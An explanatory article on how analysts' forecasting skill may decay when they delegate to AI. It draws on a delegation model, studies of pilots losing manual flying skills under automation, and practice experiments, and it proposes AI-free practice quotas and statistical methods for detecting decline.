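Suppose D is 2, as in most of Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations, and the AI's skill is 0.5. The tipping point is then one-third of tasks. Someone who delegates 40% forgets faster than they learn, falls behind the AI and delegates more. If they delegate 25% instead, they pull ahead of the AI and gradually go back to working alone. The tipping point drops to 11% if both the person and the AI have a skill of 0.8. With any given AI, less skilled people have a lower tipping point, so newcomers are at greater risk.

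Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted these equations to real data, and their example of how to fit them uses invented numbers. The basic version assumes people learn nothing from delegated tasks. In a variant where they learn from the AI's output, they keep some skill even if they delegate everything. The model also assumes that people respond to an accurate comparison of their own work with the AI's, which forecasters seldom have.

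A more serious problem is the assumption that practice eventually makes anyone perfect, and therefore better than any imperfect AI. If practice could only bring analysts to a level below the AI's, then under the second equation there would be no tipping point, and delegation would rise towards 100% from every starting point. Most ordinary forecasters now seem closer to this situation.

An office can stop the slide by reserving some questions for unaided work. Reserving a fifth of them fixes p at 0.8, and skill then settles at 0.11 if D is 2 but at 0.71 if D is 0.1. The amount of practice people need therefore depends heavily on how fast the skill fades, which nobody seems to have measured for forecasting. A second model, in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), can also produce a tipping point, but the researchers say that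 irreversible decline from AI use is still a hypothesis.

### What happened to pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and get little practice without it. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, used a simulator to test 16 Boeing 747 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer, turned off. While arriving at the airport, they strayed from an assigned speed 15% of the time without these aids and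 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Nearly all could operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. None had been practising this kind of navigation.

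Casner and colleagues also secretly made instruments fail. When an altimeter gave false readings, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures in training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

The study had no control group and no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe is better evidence of loss. Pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures, mental calculation and awareness of position had deteriorated significantly.

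Forecasting is a purely mental skill, so these results are more worrying than reassuring for forecasters, even though the pilots kept their manual skills. But the pilots' mistakes were mostly in following procedures and keeping track of a fast-moving situation. The skill of choosing a base rate and adjusting it may fade at a different speed.

Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, found that pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier airspeed in a simulator (the correlation between recent hand-flown approaches and variation in airspeed was −0.44). Total flying hours didn't predict any measure of performance. But pilots who handle the aircraft well may choose to fly by hand more often.

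*Flying the Needles* (2016) avoids some of that problem by comparing short-haul and long-haul pilots, whose schedules largely determine how much practice they get. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, those on long-haul fleets, who make only a few flights a month, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience. This suggests that an analyst's strong forecasting record from before AI arrived is a poor guide to how well they can forecast without it today.

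### How much practice is enough

Aviation regulators recommend that pilots practice flying by hand, but they don't specify an amount proven to work. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), an alert to airlines from the US regulator, the FAA, encourages pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, including entire departures and arrivals at least periodically. It leaves the decision on each flight to the captain, who should consider weather, traffic and fatigue. It also asks airlines to test manual flying in training but to avoid quotas such as ten hours a month "unless based on scientific evidence".

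A small experiment by Volz (2018) compared different amounts of practice at planning a flight by hand. Students learned to calculate headings, flight times and fuel use with a hand-operated flight computer, then returned every two weeks for five sessions. One group worked by hand every time, a second alternated between the hand-operated device and an automated version, and a third worked by hand in only the first and last sessions. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished.

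| Practice | Correct by hand, first session | Correct by hand, last session |
|---|---|---|
| By hand every time | 73% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| By hand only at the start and end | 78% | 37% |

The students who mostly used automation declined significantly more than those who always worked by hand (p = 0.045), but the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Alternating between automation and manual work looks almost as good as always working by hand, though the groups were too small to establish that.

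Even the students who always worked by hand fell to 53% by the second session, then stayed at about that level. Volz deliberately gave them no feedback after each session and suggests this is one reason for the drop. People who repeat a task without learning whether their answers were right may keep using a mediocre method. Those who practice forecasting unaided therefore need a faster source of feedback than waiting for questions to resolve.

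### A routine for forecasters

An office could have a computer pick a random share of its questions to be AI-free, deciding on each question once it was ready. The analyst would research these questions with ordinary searches and statistics, write down a base rate and reasons, and lock in a probability before seeing any AI output. This is stricter than a forecast-first design, which may let the AI help with research. The office would then reveal the AI's forecast to give the analyst some feedback the same day, and score the locked forecasts separately.

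The questions analysts answer without AI have to be chosen at random, because analysts would otherwise keep the easy ones and send the hard ones to the AI. Huang and Vishnoi also recommend randomly chosen tasks without AI, because the tasks people choose to do alone can't reliably show how skilled they are.

Experienced analysts could reasonably start by answering a fifth of their questions without AI, and newcomers in their first year could answer half. Newcomers need more practice because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. These shares are guesses, and an office should change them if scores on its tests of unaided skill fall or if the practice takes more time than it is worth.

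The loss in accuracy depends on which forecasts the office uses. Suppose it normally follows the best AI system on ForecastBench, which has a Brier score of about 0.097. If it instead used ordinary people's unaided forecasts (about 0.138) on a fifth of its questions, its average score would worsen to about 0.105, or to about 0.118 if it used them on half. The office can avoid this loss by using the locked forecasts only for practice and scoring.

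Practice without AI takes extra time. Suppose a question takes four hours alone and half an hour with AI. An experienced analyst who answers eight of 40 questions a year without AI would spend 28 extra hours, and a newcomer who answers 20 without it would spend 70. Without a time limit, the practice could take far longer. At de Neufville's estimate of a week's research per question, the experienced analyst's eight questions would take eight weeks.

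### Why a decline stays hidden

People don't reliably notice when their skills decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled at instrument flying, but performed every manoeuvre below the standard for US airline transport pilot certification.

Scores are more objective but very noisy. An office can remove some of the noise by subtracting a benchmark's Brier score from the analyst's on each question, because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores. Suppose the difference still has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, which is roughly what results when two forecasters on either side of 50% typically differ by 15 percentage points.

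To detect a true average gap of 0.02, the office would need about

(2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441 questions

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a change of 0.02 between two periods takes twice as many questions in each period, because both averages are uncertain.

| True gap or change in Brier score | Questions to detect a gap | Questions in each period to detect a change |
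|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 441 | 882 |
| 0.05 | 71 | 142 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 36 |

An analyst would need 22 years to answer 882 questions at 40 a year, and 110 years at eight AI-free questions a year. The 0.02 drop is about as large as the improvement that training made to solo forecasters' scores in the Good Judgment Project's first year. An analyst could therefore lose all the benefit of training without it ever being detectable in the scores, although a drop of 0.10 would be detectable within a few years.

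The benchmark also has to stay equally good over time. If the office compares the analyst with an AI that keeps improving, the gap between them will widen even if the analyst's skill hasn't changed. If it keeps using an old model, the model's knowledge will go out of date and the analyst will seem to improve.

### Finding it sooner

Pooling analysts' scores is the easiest remedy. Twenty analysts who each answer eight AI-free questions a year would produce 160 forecasts annually and reach 882 in five and a half years. They should answer different questions where possible, because if all 20 answered the same ones and their gaps had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide only about as much information as three independent analysts. Pooling can reveal that the office as a whole is declining, but not which analysts are.

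A cumulative-sum chart makes better use of the same scores by checking them continuously. After each question, the office subtracts the analyst's usual gap and a small allowance from the latest gap, then adds the result to a running total. If the usual gap is 0.03, the allowance is 0.01 and today's gap is 0.09, the total rises by 0.05. The total never falls below zero, so earlier good scores can't offset a recent decline. The study of Japanese endoscopists used a similar running total.

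If the alarm is set at about 2.7, the chart would, on average, give a false alarm about once every 1,000 questions and detect a lasting decline of 0.02 after about 180 questions. The 20 analysts with separate questions would need little more than a year to reach 180. But these figures assume that the office already knows the usual gap, which would take several hundred earlier forecasts to estimate well.

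The office can score analysts the same day by using resolved questions whose outcomes they don't know. Scoring the squared distance between an analyst's probability and a good archived forecast also removes most of the luck from the score. If that squared distance has a standard deviation of 0.06 across questions, detecting a change of 0.02 takes about 142 questions in each period instead of 882. At ten minutes per question, ten analysts could split the 142 questions and each finish in under two and a half hours.

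To even out the difficulty of the tests, half the analysts could answer one set of questions first and another a year later, while the rest answer them in the reverse order. The method would unfairly penalise an analyst who was right when the archived forecast was wrong, so the office should also check the outcomes. It also would not test how well analysts find evidence.

None of these methods can show that AI caused a decline. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that people may do worse after losing a useful tool only because they no longer have it, and that the right comparison is with how they would have changed if they had never used it. An office could get that comparison from a three-phase test like those on learners, by giving AI to a random half of its analysts for a season while the other half waits.

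The Polish colonoscopy centres randomised days, but the office would have to randomise people, not just days or questions. If both groups of analysts answer the same questions, an unusually hard set affects them equally. The first unaided phase also lets the office account for differences in ability that existed before the AI arrived.

A randomized trial needs more people than most offices have. With the same noise as before, two groups of 30 people answering 30 questions each would be about enough to detect a difference of 0.02. An office that made half its staff wait could also lose a season of better forecasts. A large forecasting platform could run the trial more easily with volunteers, and smaller offices could use the results to decide how many AI-free questions their analysts need.
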